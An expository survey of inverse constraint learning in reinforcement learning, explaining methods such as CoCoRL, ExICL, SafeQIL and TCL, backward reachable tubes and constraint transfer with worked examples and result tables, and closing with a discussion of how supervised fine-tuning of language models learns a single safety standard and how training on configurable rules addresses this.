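Many methods use a probabilistic version that allows for some randomness in the expert. In the form given in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the probability of N recorded trajectories under a hard constraint C is

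p(τ₁, …, τ_N | C) = Πᵢ e^(r(τᵢ)) · 1[C allows τᵢ] / Z_C^N

where Z_C is the sum of e^(r(τ)) over all the trajectories that C allows. Banning something the expert did makes this probability zero, so the method can never infer a ban on the school street. Banning something the expert never did leaves the numerator unchanged and makes Z_C smaller, so the records become more probable.

How much a ban raises the probability of the recorded trips depends on how attractive the unused option was. Suppose the weights e^r are 4 for the school street, 1 for the ring road and 1 for the river road. A ban on the river road then makes each recorded trip 6/5 times as probable, and 100 trips together about 83 million times as probable. If the river road's weight is only 0.01, the factor for 100 trips is 1.22.

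Even this weak evidence favours a ban, so a method that only maximised the probability would forbid everything the expert did not do. Developers of these methods therefore usually look for the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behaviour well. But Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* that the smallest constraint is not necessarily the one the expert obeyed.

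### A game between policies and constraints

Kim and colleagues look for the highest-reward policy that is at least as safe as the expert under every cost function the developer considers possible:

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in F

Here J(π, r) and J(π, c) are the total reward and cost of an episode, and F is the class of possible cost functions. They treat the problem as a game with two alternating moves:

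1. Constrained reinforcement learning finds a high-reward policy for the current cost function, using the expert's own cost as the limit.
2. The algorithm compares all the policies found so far with the expert. It then picks the cost function that assigns the policies the most cost relative to the expert.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the second step as training a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The classifier resembles GAIL's discriminator, but the learner here also has a known task reward and can be safer than the expert instead of matching it.

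Kim and colleagues prove that if F contains the true cost function, at least one of the cost functions found this way leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks with more rounds. The expert does not have to be optimal. However, the guarantee is only relative to the expert, so for the van it ensures a school-street share of about 0.8, which a plain copy of the driver already achieves.

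If F contains every possible cost function, only a policy with the expert's occupancy measure qualifies, so the game reduces to imitation. Any other policy spends more time than the expert on at least one state-action pair, and it is less safe than the expert under a cost function that is positive only for that pair. A smaller F gives the learner more freedom, but the developer has to know in advance what kinds of things could be dangerous.

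Kim and colleagues tested small classes on a simulated four-legged robot that had to obey either a speed limit or a boundary line. The learned cost could depend only on speed in one case and only on position in the other, and in both cases it converged to the true constraint. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the learner earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. (Even with a good expert, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, methods of this kind recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves.)

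### Why several tasks help

Learners usually earn a bonus for randomness, so they occasionally visit every state they can reach. The easiest way to distinguish such a learner from the expert is to penalize every state the expert did not visit. These penalties do little harm in the original task but can block other tasks. For example, a ban on the river road makes no difference to a driver who is going to the shop and prefers the other two roads, but it would stop deliveries to a farm beside the river.

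If the records also included trips to the farm, they would contradict the ban. Kim and colleagues' multi-task version uses this kind of evidence. It trains a separate policy for each task, using that task's known reward, but requires a single cost function under which all the experts are safe.

One test used a maze whose walls a robot could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The experts demonstrated ten tasks with different goals. A cost function learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate cost function for each task and then combining them, by averaging or by taking the largest value at each point, also failed. A single cost function learned from all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

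Recovering a constraint exactly takes much more data. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must prevent each expert from earning a higher reward. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the condition requires 400 experts. Kim and colleagues also prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, the learner will be nearly as safe as the experts on average over new tasks, though it may still be unsafe in some.

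A developer who can still request demonstrations can choose more informative ones. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects start and goal positions close to the suspected unsafe region, so that the shortest safe route runs along its edge.

### A safe set that needs no reward function

The driver's reward function is usually unknown, but CoCoRL, the method introduced in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), works without it. The method assumes only that all the demonstrators obeyed the same constraints and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speeding or driving too close to another car.

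Let f(π) be the list of policy π's discounted feature totals, and let π₁, …, π_k be the demonstrators' policies. CoCoRL accepts any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

f(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

Geometrically, these points form the convex hull of the demonstrations, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The safety proof takes one line. Because cost is linear in the features, the new policy's cost is the same weighted average of the demonstrators' costs:

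C(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ C(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ d = d

The argument works for each constraint separately and doesn't require knowing the limits or the weights in the cost functions. It also holds for demonstrators who were safe but did the task badly.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The hull has flat sides, so some set of linear constraints describes it exactly. Every demonstrator obeys those constraints, so they might be the true ones, in which case everything outside the hull is unsafe.

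### One expert gives a single point

The convex hull of one demonstration is a single point, so with one expert, the only policies guaranteed to be safe are those whose feature averages exactly match the expert's.

If the features are the shares of trips on the three roads, the driver's point is (0.8, 0.2, 0). Only the driver's own policy has these shares. Even a van that always takes the ring road is not guaranteed to be safe, because the driver may have been obeying a 20% limit on ring road trips. The guarantee also covers only the driver's constraints. If the city's limit is 0.4, the driver's policy, which is the only one in the guaranteed set, is unsafe.

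Suppose a second driver obeys the same rules and takes the school street on 20% of trips and the ring road on 80%. Any school-street share between 20% and 80% is then safe under those rules. The city's preferred 40:60 mixture falls within this range, but nothing in the records distinguishes it from an 80:20 mixture.

A second driver can also reveal what is unsafe. Suppose each driver did the best the rules allowed, had a reward that was linear in the features, and strictly preferred their own mixture to the other's. The first driver would then have gone past the school even more often if the rules had allowed it, so shares above 80% must be unsafe. By the same reasoning, shares below 20% must also be unsafe. With only one driver and an unknown reward, the records do not prove any policy unsafe.

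A developer can learn more about which policies are safe from one expert by making stronger assumptions. If the only relevant feature is the share of trips past the school, every policy with the driver's 80% share is safe, even if the other 20% of trips use the river road. If lowering that share never makes a policy less safe, every share below 80% is safe too. Neither assumption comes from the driver's records. Lindner and colleagues' theorem lets the developer choose the features but does not assume that less of a feature is safer.

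### Driving straight after demonstrations of turns

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way junction, where a car could turn left or right or go straight. The constraints limited speeding to 20% of time steps, driving too close to another car to 20%, leaving the road to 10% and collisions to 5%. Computer-generated demonstrators obeyed these limits but differed in their destinations and their preferences about speed and steering.

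In the most informative test, the demonstrations showed only left and right turns, and the learner was then rewarded for going straight. CoCoRL produced safe policies that went straight, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the safe set, so the car defaulted to waiting at the junction, which is safe but earns no reward.

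The imitation baseline failed this test, although Lindner and colleagues gave it perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies. It could only select the copy that did best under the new reward, and every copy turned. When the task stayed the same, the baseline did better than CoCoRL because it avoided optimisation errors.

CoCoRL could go straight because the features described only the four kinds of unsafe event. Lindner and colleagues left out the features that recorded the car's destination. With those features included, every demonstration, and therefore every point in the hull, would have had a value of zero for going straight, however many turning demonstrations there were. CoCoRL learned the acceptable rates of speeding and close driving from the demonstrations, but it relied on the developer's knowledge that destination does not affect safety.

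Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant, but object that it forces the learner to replay what the experts did, which could work very poorly for a new task. This is true if the features describe each state-action pair. With a few well-chosen features, the learner need not replay the experts, because very different behaviour can have the same feature averages, as the junction test shows.

### Why an inferred reward can be unsafe

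If we ignore the constraints and infer a reward from the expert's behaviour, the reward may not reflect them. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a problem with one state and two actions. Suppose a van may take each of two roads on at most half of its trips. It can comply only by splitting its trips equally between them.

A reward that makes this policy optimal must be the same for both roads, since otherwise the van would do better by always taking the road with the higher reward. But then always taking the first road is also optimal, and it breaks the rule. A learner that maximises the inferred reward may therefore choose an unsafe policy. This example assumes ordinary reward maximisation. A learner with the entropy bonus described in the previous section would split its trips equally.

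Their second result does not depend on the bonus. Suppose this rule requires two drivers to split their trips equally, but one values the roads equally and the other prefers the second road by 1. No single penalty added to both rewards can explain this, because the penalty on the second road would have to exceed the penalty on the first by 0 for one driver and by 1 for the other. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the learned cost separately for each task, as a Lagrange multiplier does.

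In experiments on a grid of 100 cells, none of three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning found safe policies, even though one was given the demonstrators' true rewards. CoCoRL's policies were always safe. At the junction, cars with inferred rewards usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars when this earned more reward. Violations were much more frequent when the destination changed, probably because the learned penalty was the wrong size for the new reward.

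### Returning several candidate constraints

When many constraints explain the same expert's behavior, an algorithm that returns only one hides the ambiguity. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the full set of cost functions under which the expert earns the most reward while obeying the constraint. Zhao and colleagues' method, Exploratory Inverse Constraint Learning (ExICL), searches this set for a varied selection and lets the developer choose among them.

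Checking a candidate normally means training a new policy under it, which is slow. ExICL instead trains one diffusion model on recorded trajectories and steers it towards high reward and low cost under the candidate:

p(τ) ∝ p_data(τ) · e^(r(τ) − λc(τ))

A candidate is acceptable if the steered model reproduces the expert's trajectories. Otherwise, the algorithm adjusts the cost function and tries again. It then looks for another candidate and gives a bonus to those that differ from the ones already found. A separate setting controls how much behaviour the candidates forbid.

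In three simulated mazes, ExICL reached the goal with an average cost of at most 0.01, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 for behaviour cloning. Zhao and colleagues used only the least restrictive candidates in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well the others would work. Simulated robots moved in visibly different ways under different candidates. Under one, a walking robot lifted its foot higher.

The candidates assigned similar costs to the expert's trajectories but widely different costs to trajectories that broke the true constraint. This is expected because every candidate has to permit what the expert did, while the data contain little information about how bad the alternatives are. For the same reason, ExICL would reject the city's rule as a candidate for the delivery driver, since a limit of 0.4 would rule out the driver's own behaviour. The method also needs a known reward and recordings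 from non-experts, which a single expert's dataset does not include.

### Avoiding unfamiliar states without naming a constraint

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that treats unfamiliar states as potentially unsafe and trains the learner to return to familiar ones, without inferring a constraint. SafeQIL needs a known task reward and practice in the environment.

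They designed it partly to correct a weakness in the method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues presented in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. That method scores a trajectory by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. If each of 1,000 steps scores 0.99, the trajectory scores only about 0.00004. A single step with a low probability can also give the whole trajectory a low score, even if the learner recovers immediately afterwards.

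SafeQIL scores individual steps using a discriminator that estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations. The learner mostly receives the ordinary task reward in familiar states and a penalty of log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar states, the algorithm also discourages estimates of future reward that exceed the value of a similar demonstrated state. An unfamiliar shortcut therefore can't score well merely because it is untried, but an action that leads back to familiar states still can.

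Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks. The table gives average cost and reward per episode. VICRL, from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimates a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | Human | Reward only, no safety | GAIL | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 / 11.4 | 49 / 27.5 | 45 / 7.2 | 63 / 21.9 | 34 / 5.3 |
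| Circle within boundaries | 0 / 24.3 | 392 / 58.8 | 34 / 11.9 | 5 / 26.3 | 29 / 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 299 / 19.5 | 98 / 0.1 | 35 / −14.1 | 70 / −3.8 |
| Push a box | 0 / 7.5 | 245 / 1.5 | 88 / 0.8 | 56 / −9.1 | 57 / −0.6 |

SafeQIL cut safety costs by 30% to 92% compared with a reward-only learner. VICRL had lower safety costs in three tasks but performed very badly in two of them. In the goal task, VICRL was less safe than the reward-only learner.

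No learner came close to the humans, who never incurred a cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks. It is also unclear how much the limit on estimated values helps, because removing it in the goal task lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, although the results then varied much more across the three training runs.

These demonstrators obeyed the rule, but if the demonstrator breaks it, SafeQIL creates the wrong incentive. The school street is the most familiar road in the delivery records, so the van would earn the ordinary reward there and a penalty for trying the river road.

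### Experts who obeyed different rules

A dataset may also combine experts who followed different constraints. For example, lorries need a larger gap from the vehicle in front than cars do. A single inferred constraint will be wrong for at least one group, and the recordings may not show which vehicles are lorries.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (2023), sort the trajectories by type of expert before inferring the constraints. This is possible in principle because different policies have different occupancy measures, meaning that they visit state-action pairs with different frequencies. Their algorithm estimates these frequencies for each type of expert and assigns every trajectory to the type that fits it best. It then infers a constraint and trains a policy for each type, and repeats the process as the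 estimates improve.

The researchers tested the algorithm on robots of two types, which had to stay out of opposite areas. On a simulated running robot, neither type's policy broke its constraint, whereas a method that inferred one constraint for both types had violation rates of 100% and 50%. The algorithm did worse on a swimming robot, with violation rates of 55% and 28%, compared with 79% and 100% for the single-constraint method. It also recovered when the researchers deliberately started it with 20% of the trajectories in the wrong groups.

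In data from real motorway traffic, one group of vehicles kept at least 20 metres from the car in front and the other kept at least 40. The policies learned for the first group stayed above 20 metres, and those for the second mostly stayed above 40.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that experts share the same constraints but behave differently because their preferences differ. It groups the trajectories and learns separate reward weights for each group, along with one set of constraints for everyone. If one group of drivers avoids the school, this method could attribute that to preference, whereas a method that assumes experts have different constraints could attribute it to a rule.

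Sorting can help with a new constraint if some of the experts already obeyed it. If the delivery records covered a year in which the driver's employer banned the school street during term time, the trips would fall into two groups, and the term-time group would show how to deliver parcels without passing the school. But an algorithm set to find two groups would also split the original records, in which the driver just varies the route, into school-street trips and ring road trips. It could then infer a school ban that the driver never followed. The developer would still have to decide which group the van should imitate.

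## Do constraints learned from an expert survive a change of body or environment?

A constraint inferred from one expert would be more useful if a developer could reuse it on another machine or in another place. The rule "don't hit the tree" applies to every car, but Mohamad Qadri and colleagues showed in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the constraint an algorithm infers from safe driving also depends on how well the demonstrator's car could stop and steer.

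### Failure and the point of no return

Suppose a tree lies across a narrow track, so a car can avoid it only by stopping. The car's state consists of its distance x from the tree and its speed v. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, here x ≤ 0. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and also every state from which the car can no longer avoid failure. If the brakes slow the car by b m/s², it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the tube consists of the failure set and all states with

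x < v²/(2b)

The car from the safety-layer example brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, while a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. Because their stopping distances differ, the two cars have different tubes even though they have the same failure set.

The general definition also accounts for disturbances such as wind. Like Geiger and Straehle's test for safe actions, it assumes the worst case the model allows.

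### Why safe demonstrations cannot separate the two

A driver who maximises reward while avoiding the failure set has the same policies to choose from as one who maximises the same reward while avoiding the whole tube. The first can never enter the tube, because a crash would follow, and the second never enters the failure set, because the tube contains it. The same policies are therefore best for both drivers, and their recordings will look alike however many a developer collects.

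This argument assumes that entering the tube always leads to failure. With disturbances, the tube includes states from which only the worst gusts cause a crash, so a driver could pass through them unharmed on a calm day. The proof therefore applies to experts who guard against the worst case.

Qadri and colleagues then proved that constraint inference finds the tube. They analysed the game between policies and constraints described in the previous section, with a learner that earns a bonus for randomness. In the first round there is no constraint yet, so the learner spends some time in every state. The best classifier for distinguishing its states from the expert's gives each state the score

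ĉ(s) = log [ρ_learner(s) / ρ_E(s)]

where each ρ is now the share of time spent in a state. If the learner spends 1% of its time in a state and the expert 0.1%, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the score is finite everywhere else, and the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube.

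The condition that the expert visits every safe state is hard to meet. With one expert, the inferred constraint can contain the tube plus safe states the expert had no reason to visit, like the river road in the previous section. Demonstrations of several tasks again help, because the experts only have to cover the safe states together.

### Giving one car's constraint to another

Suppose a developer learns the constraint from the car with better brakes and installs it as an alarm in the other car. When that car is travelling at 20 m/s, the alarm goes off 25 metres from the tree. The car brakes immediately but still hits the tree at about 12 m/s. The constraint is too permissive as a test of whether the car's current state is safe.

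The same constraint works if the developer uses it to plan whole journeys and knows the second car's dynamics. The planner has to keep the second car out of the first car's tube, and with the weaker brakes it can do so only by braking at least 40 metres from the tree. In general, if the second car's tube contains the first car's, any policy that keeps the second car out of its own tube also keeps it out of the first car's, and any policy that avoids the first car's tube also avoids the tree. The constraint therefore allows exactly the policies that are safe for the second car.

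Qadri and colleagues reach this conclusion for a demonstrator that can always stop or turn away at the last moment, whose tube is the same as the failure set. They expect a moderately agile demonstrator's constraint to make a less agile machine overcautious. But they also assume that the less agile machine's tube contains the demonstrator's, which, by the argument above, rules out any extra caution.

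In the opposite direction, a constraint learned from the car with worse brakes is too cautious for the car with better brakes. The car with worse brakes never travels at 20 m/s within 40 metres of the tree, so the constraint forbids the other car from doing so. That car must then start braking 40 metres away and takes 4 seconds to stop. Without the constraint, it could drive on at 20 m/s for 15 metres before braking and stop after 3.25 seconds in all. If it starts 30 metres from the tree at 20 m/s, no policy satisfies the constraint, although the car could stop in time.

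### Tests with an agile and a sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of a simulated car that had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle. Both moved forward at 0.6 units per second by default, and disturbances could push them by up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5, enough to reverse faster than the disturbances could push it forward. The other could change its speed by only 0.7 and turned less than half as fast.

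The experts were programs that knew where the obstacle was, and they demonstrated about 200 pairs of start and goal positions for each car. The researchers computed the true tubes from the known obstacle and dynamics. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was visibly larger. The inferred constraints resembled the true tubes for both cars. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to areas that the demonstrations covered poorly.

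These experiments confirm that the inferred constraint depends on the body. They do not test what happens when one car drives under the other's constraint, a case that Qadri and colleagues analysed only in theory.

A tube is often more useful than a failure set if the body stays the same. The learner should need less practice because it doesn't have to discover which states lead to a crash. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* applies the same kind of inference to build control barrier functions, which safety layers use.

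To transfer constraints to other bodies, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. Every constraint includes the failure set, so it stays forbidden, while states from which failure is unavoidable for only some bodies become allowed. They have not tested this idea.

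In the braking example, the states that both constraints forbid are the better car's tube, so the worse car's recordings add nothing. The method helps more if the machines have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that steers well. It is also sensitive to mistakes, because it permits any state that even one constraint wrongly permits. If each of ten constraints independently misses 5% of the obstacle, the method leaves about 40% of it unprotected.

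### Why earlier transfers succeeded

Two earlier studies reported that learned constraints did transfer. Anwar and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, to move away from its starting point without going more than three units backwards. They inferred this boundary from an expert's demonstrations and applied it unchanged to two other robots. One was the same ant with two legs disabled. The other was a simple point robot rewarded for a different task, moving in a circle with a radius of 10 units.

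Both robots reached expert-level performance with the inferred constraint. Two simpler methods, an ordinary classifier and a variant of GAIL, also prevented all violations, but the constraints they learned forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the boundary, even though crossing it ended the episode. The GAIL variant had worked as well as Anwar and colleagues' method on the original ant, so success with the expert's own body and task is weak evidence that a learned constraint will transfer.

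These results are compatible with the theorem. One reason is that a walking robot can probably stop or turn within a short distance, so its tube extends only slightly beyond the boundary. Another is that Anwar and colleagues trained a new policy for each robot under the inferred constraint, which lets the new robot learn how early it has to turn, as with the planner for the car with worse brakes.

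The third reason applies only to the point robot. It has no legs, so the researchers had to relearn the constraint using only the ant's horizontal position. A constraint on position alone cannot represent a tube that depends on speed. In the car example, a driver who sometimes creeps up to the tree shows that every position in front of it can be safe at some speed. A constraint on position then forbids only the tree, and each car can work out its own braking distance. Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on the dynamics, but the developer has to know which features those are. For example, position alone is not enough if entering an area is dangerous only at high speed.

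In the second study, Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, dealt with a different obstacle to transfer: the expert's task can leak into the inferred constraint. If every demonstration ends at the same shelf, for example, an algorithm may infer that all other shelves are forbidden. Their method, TCL, first infers a total reward from the demonstrations and then splits it into two parts:

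r = r_task + r_constraint

The developer chooses a few features that the task reward may use. From these features, TCL builds the task reward that comes closest to reproducing the expert's behaviour, and treats whatever that reward doesn't explain as a penalty for breaking the constraint. In one test, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15°. The task reward could use only the positions of the tray and the goal, so the constraint penalty had to account for any avoidance of tilting.

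Jang and colleagues recorded 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested TCL in 6,000 simulated tray-carrying environments, half of them with random start and goal positions. The limit on tilting stayed the same, but the tests included two new objects. TCL completed the task without dropping the object up to 89.1% of the time. Its success rate was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues. Most competing methods succeeded much less often with new objects. TCL also had the fewest violations on 100 new curved walls that a robot had to follow at a fixed distance, and on 100 new surfaces that it had to wipe with enough pressure. A real robot arm that had learned from the bar demonstrations carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far.

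A new object changes the dynamics because it balances and tips differently. But Jang and colleagues trained a new policy for each setting, so the robot could learn to handle the object under the old constraint. Their experiments do not show how many of the remaining failures came from a tube that no longer fitted.

TCL would not help with a stricter limit. It sets the cost limit at the highest learned cost in the demonstrations, so that everything the expert did remains acceptable. If the expert let objects tilt by 14° and a new customer allowed only 10°, the learned constraint would still permit 14°.

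Later work extended transfer to rules about the order of events. *ILCL* (2025) expresses constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "keep contact until the peg is in the hole". A robot learned a rule about stable contact in simulation, then followed it while inserting a real peg in new settings, though the rule again did not change. By contrast, *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) found that differences between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements.

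### Adjusting caution for a new task

If a constraint does not quite fit a new setting, a developer may want to make the learner more careful without collecting new demonstrations. *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) learns a probability distribution over constraints from demonstrations of several tasks. The developer can then choose how much weight to give bad outcomes.

One measure they use for this is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose a manoeuvre has a penalty of 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest. Its average penalty is 1 over all cases, 5 over the worst 20%, and 10 over the worst 10%. A learner that averages over only the worst cases will therefore avoid manoeuvres that look acceptable on average.

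In a version of Lindner and colleagues' junction test, the method learned from demonstrations of left and right turns, then had to reach a new destination among more aggressive drivers. The four safety limits stayed the same. With more demonstrations, the car earned more reward and broke the limits less often.

Yoo and Seo also tested four simulated control tasks in which only the reward changed. The table gives the average true cost per episode, which was not available to the learners during training. The first comparison method infers a reward for each demonstrated task and adds the average of these rewards to the new reward. The second infers a constraint from each task and averages the constraints.

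| Task | Cost limit | Averaged rewards | Averaged constraints | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | 0.5 | 4.26 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 5 | 99.4 | 86.1 | 3.66 |
| Go round a hazard | 10 | 98.7 | 74.7 | 4.32 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 25 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 20.3 |

DIAL was the only method that met the limits. It also earned the most reward on the hill and about as much as the others in the next two tasks. In the last task, it earned 10.6, compared with 13.3 for the unsafe learner with averaged rewards.

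Yoo and Seo recommend a cautious setting if the experts worked close to the safety boundary and a less cautious one if they stayed far from it. The developer has to know which is the case but may not be able to tell from the recordings alone. More caution could also compensate for weaker brakes, but these tests did not change the agent's body, so they don't show how much caution would be enough.

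### Preparing for unknown dynamics

A developer who can state the cost function does not need to infer a constraint and can prepare directly for changes in the dynamics. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) describes a way to do this without demonstrations. The method first trains a guide policy to move around safely in a simulator while disturbances distort its actions. A second policy, the student, then learns the task in the new environment. The student acts until something unsafe happens, and the guide then takes over for the rest of the episode.

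The disturbances stand in for changes in the machine. If noise that averages zero replaces 29% of each command, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² slows at only about 5.7 m/s² on average. A policy trained this way has to start braking about 35 metres from the tree instead of 25, which would still be too late for the car that needs 40.

Zubia and colleagues prove that if the possible new dynamics vary only within bounds, there is some distance δ such that any policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the simulator's is also safe in the new environment. The theorem requires the new cost limit to be at least as loose as the old one. It does not guarantee that such a policy exists, and a policy that does nothing may meet the safety condition without helping the student.

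They tested guides on a small simulated robot under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. The hazards and cost limits stayed the same. The table shows a guide's average cost over all combinations and its cost in the worst one.

| Environment | Cost limit | No noise, average / worst | 29% noise, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 317 / 805 | 0.1 / 3.2 |
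| Five hazards | 8 | 269 / 863 | 18 / 96 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable vases | 25 | 89 / 537 | 168 / 859 |

Noise made the guide safe in the first environment and much safer in the second, but not in the third. Zubia and colleagues trained too few guides to say which amount of noise is best. When they made the robot 50% heavier and halved its friction in the second environment, a student with the noise-trained guide was almost completely safe from the start, but a student with an ordinary guide was not. However, a guide that was robust on its own did not always protect its student. In the first environment, the 29% guide protected its student exceptionally badly under the worst dynamics.

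### When the rule changes as well

All these experiments kept the rule itself fixed. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which the reward, the dynamics and the forbidden region may all change. It compares storing what is learned from an expert as a separate constraint with storing it as a penalty added to the reward.

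A penalty is easier to learn than a separate constraint, which in their bounds needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data, or 100 times as much for γ = 0.9. But a penalty only has to be large enough to explain the expert's choices under the old reward. Suppose an employer bans the school street, so the driver always takes the ring road. With the earlier values of 10 for the school street and 7 for the ring road, a penalty of 4 explains this choice. If a delivery by the school street later becomes worth 12, it scores 8 after the penalty, which is more than 7, so the van takes the banned street. A strict constraint would keep the van off that street whatever the delivery was worth.

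Yue and colleagues confirmed this in four small gridworlds. The forbidden cells stayed the same, but the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. Policies trained with the old penalties entered forbidden cells, while those trained with the inferred constraints learned to avoid them and earned as much reward as the expert. They also prove that if the forbidden region stays the same, the loss in performance is small when the old and new dynamics are similar and the inferred constraint was already accurate.

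Their safety guarantee for a changed rule is narrower, applying only to rules without exceptions and only to state-action pairs that are forbidden in both the old and the new environment. For the two cars, being 30 metres from the tree at 20 m/s is unsafe only with the worse brakes, so the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also doesn't help if the city replaces a ban on the school street with one on the ring road, because the two bans do not overlap.

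## Does the same problem arise in language models trained on demonstrations?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts x with good answers y and adjust the model to minimise

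−Σ log p(y | x)

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analysed. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the method can teach a model anything that people can demonstrate, but not what they can judge without being able to demonstrate it.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) proved that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method, so a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. That reward still reflects the demonstrators' safety standard, because it explains all the answers they gave, including their refusals.

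### One set of answers teaches one standard

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) includes safety rules for organisations with different needs. The rules for a game studio allow blood and dead bodies in fight scenes, but not severed limbs. The rules for a children's book publisher working in Arab and Islamic regions allow no alcohol. Suppose the people who write a model's training answers refuse to describe a bloody battle but will write a story about someone opening a bar. A model trained on those answers would be too strict for the studio and too loose for the publisher.

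For any prompt, the loss is smallest when the model's probability of refusing equals the share of refusals among the demonstrated answers. More answers from the same people only make the estimate of that share more precise. Adding answers from the studio and the publisher doesn't help either, unless the prompt shows whose rules apply. If each supplies half the data, and the studio always describes the battle while the publisher always refuses, the model will refuse both of them half the time.

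A deployer can state the rule in the prompt, but the model can learn to ignore it if all the training answers follow one standard, because the right answer then never depends on the stated rule. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) describes this problem in models that check content for violations. Such a model often learns to link certain content with a fixed label, so a new policy in the prompt may not change the label it assigns.

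### Training on many rules at once

Earlier methods, such as constitutional AI (2022), trained a model to follow one written set of principles, so developers had to retrain it if the principles changed. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to follow whatever rules the deployer puts in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

Each rule allows some of eight categories of risky content, such as violence and privacy violations, and forbids the others. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and ten templates word each one differently, for a total of 2,560 versions. Each of about 40,000 prompts is paired with four rules, chosen so that the same request is acceptable under some and unacceptable under others.

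GPT-4o and a copy of it without safety training then wrote several answers for each pair. GPT-4o also identified the risks in each answer, and the researchers added up penalties:

- 0.1 for each allowed category of risk
- 1 for not addressing the request
- 3 for each forbidden category of risk

Suppose a user asks how to steal someone's identity, and the rule allows financial crime but not privacy violations. An answer that involves both has a penalty of 3.1, so refusing, which has a penalty of 1, is better. If the rule allowed both categories, the same answer would have a penalty of 0.2 and be better than refusing.

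This produced 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on the better answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Zhang and colleagues left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of training. They then tested the model, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 3,200 prompts under eight rules, three of which allowed one of these categories. The table gives GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. The remaining answers were refusals or otherwise unhelpful, which is sometimes correct.

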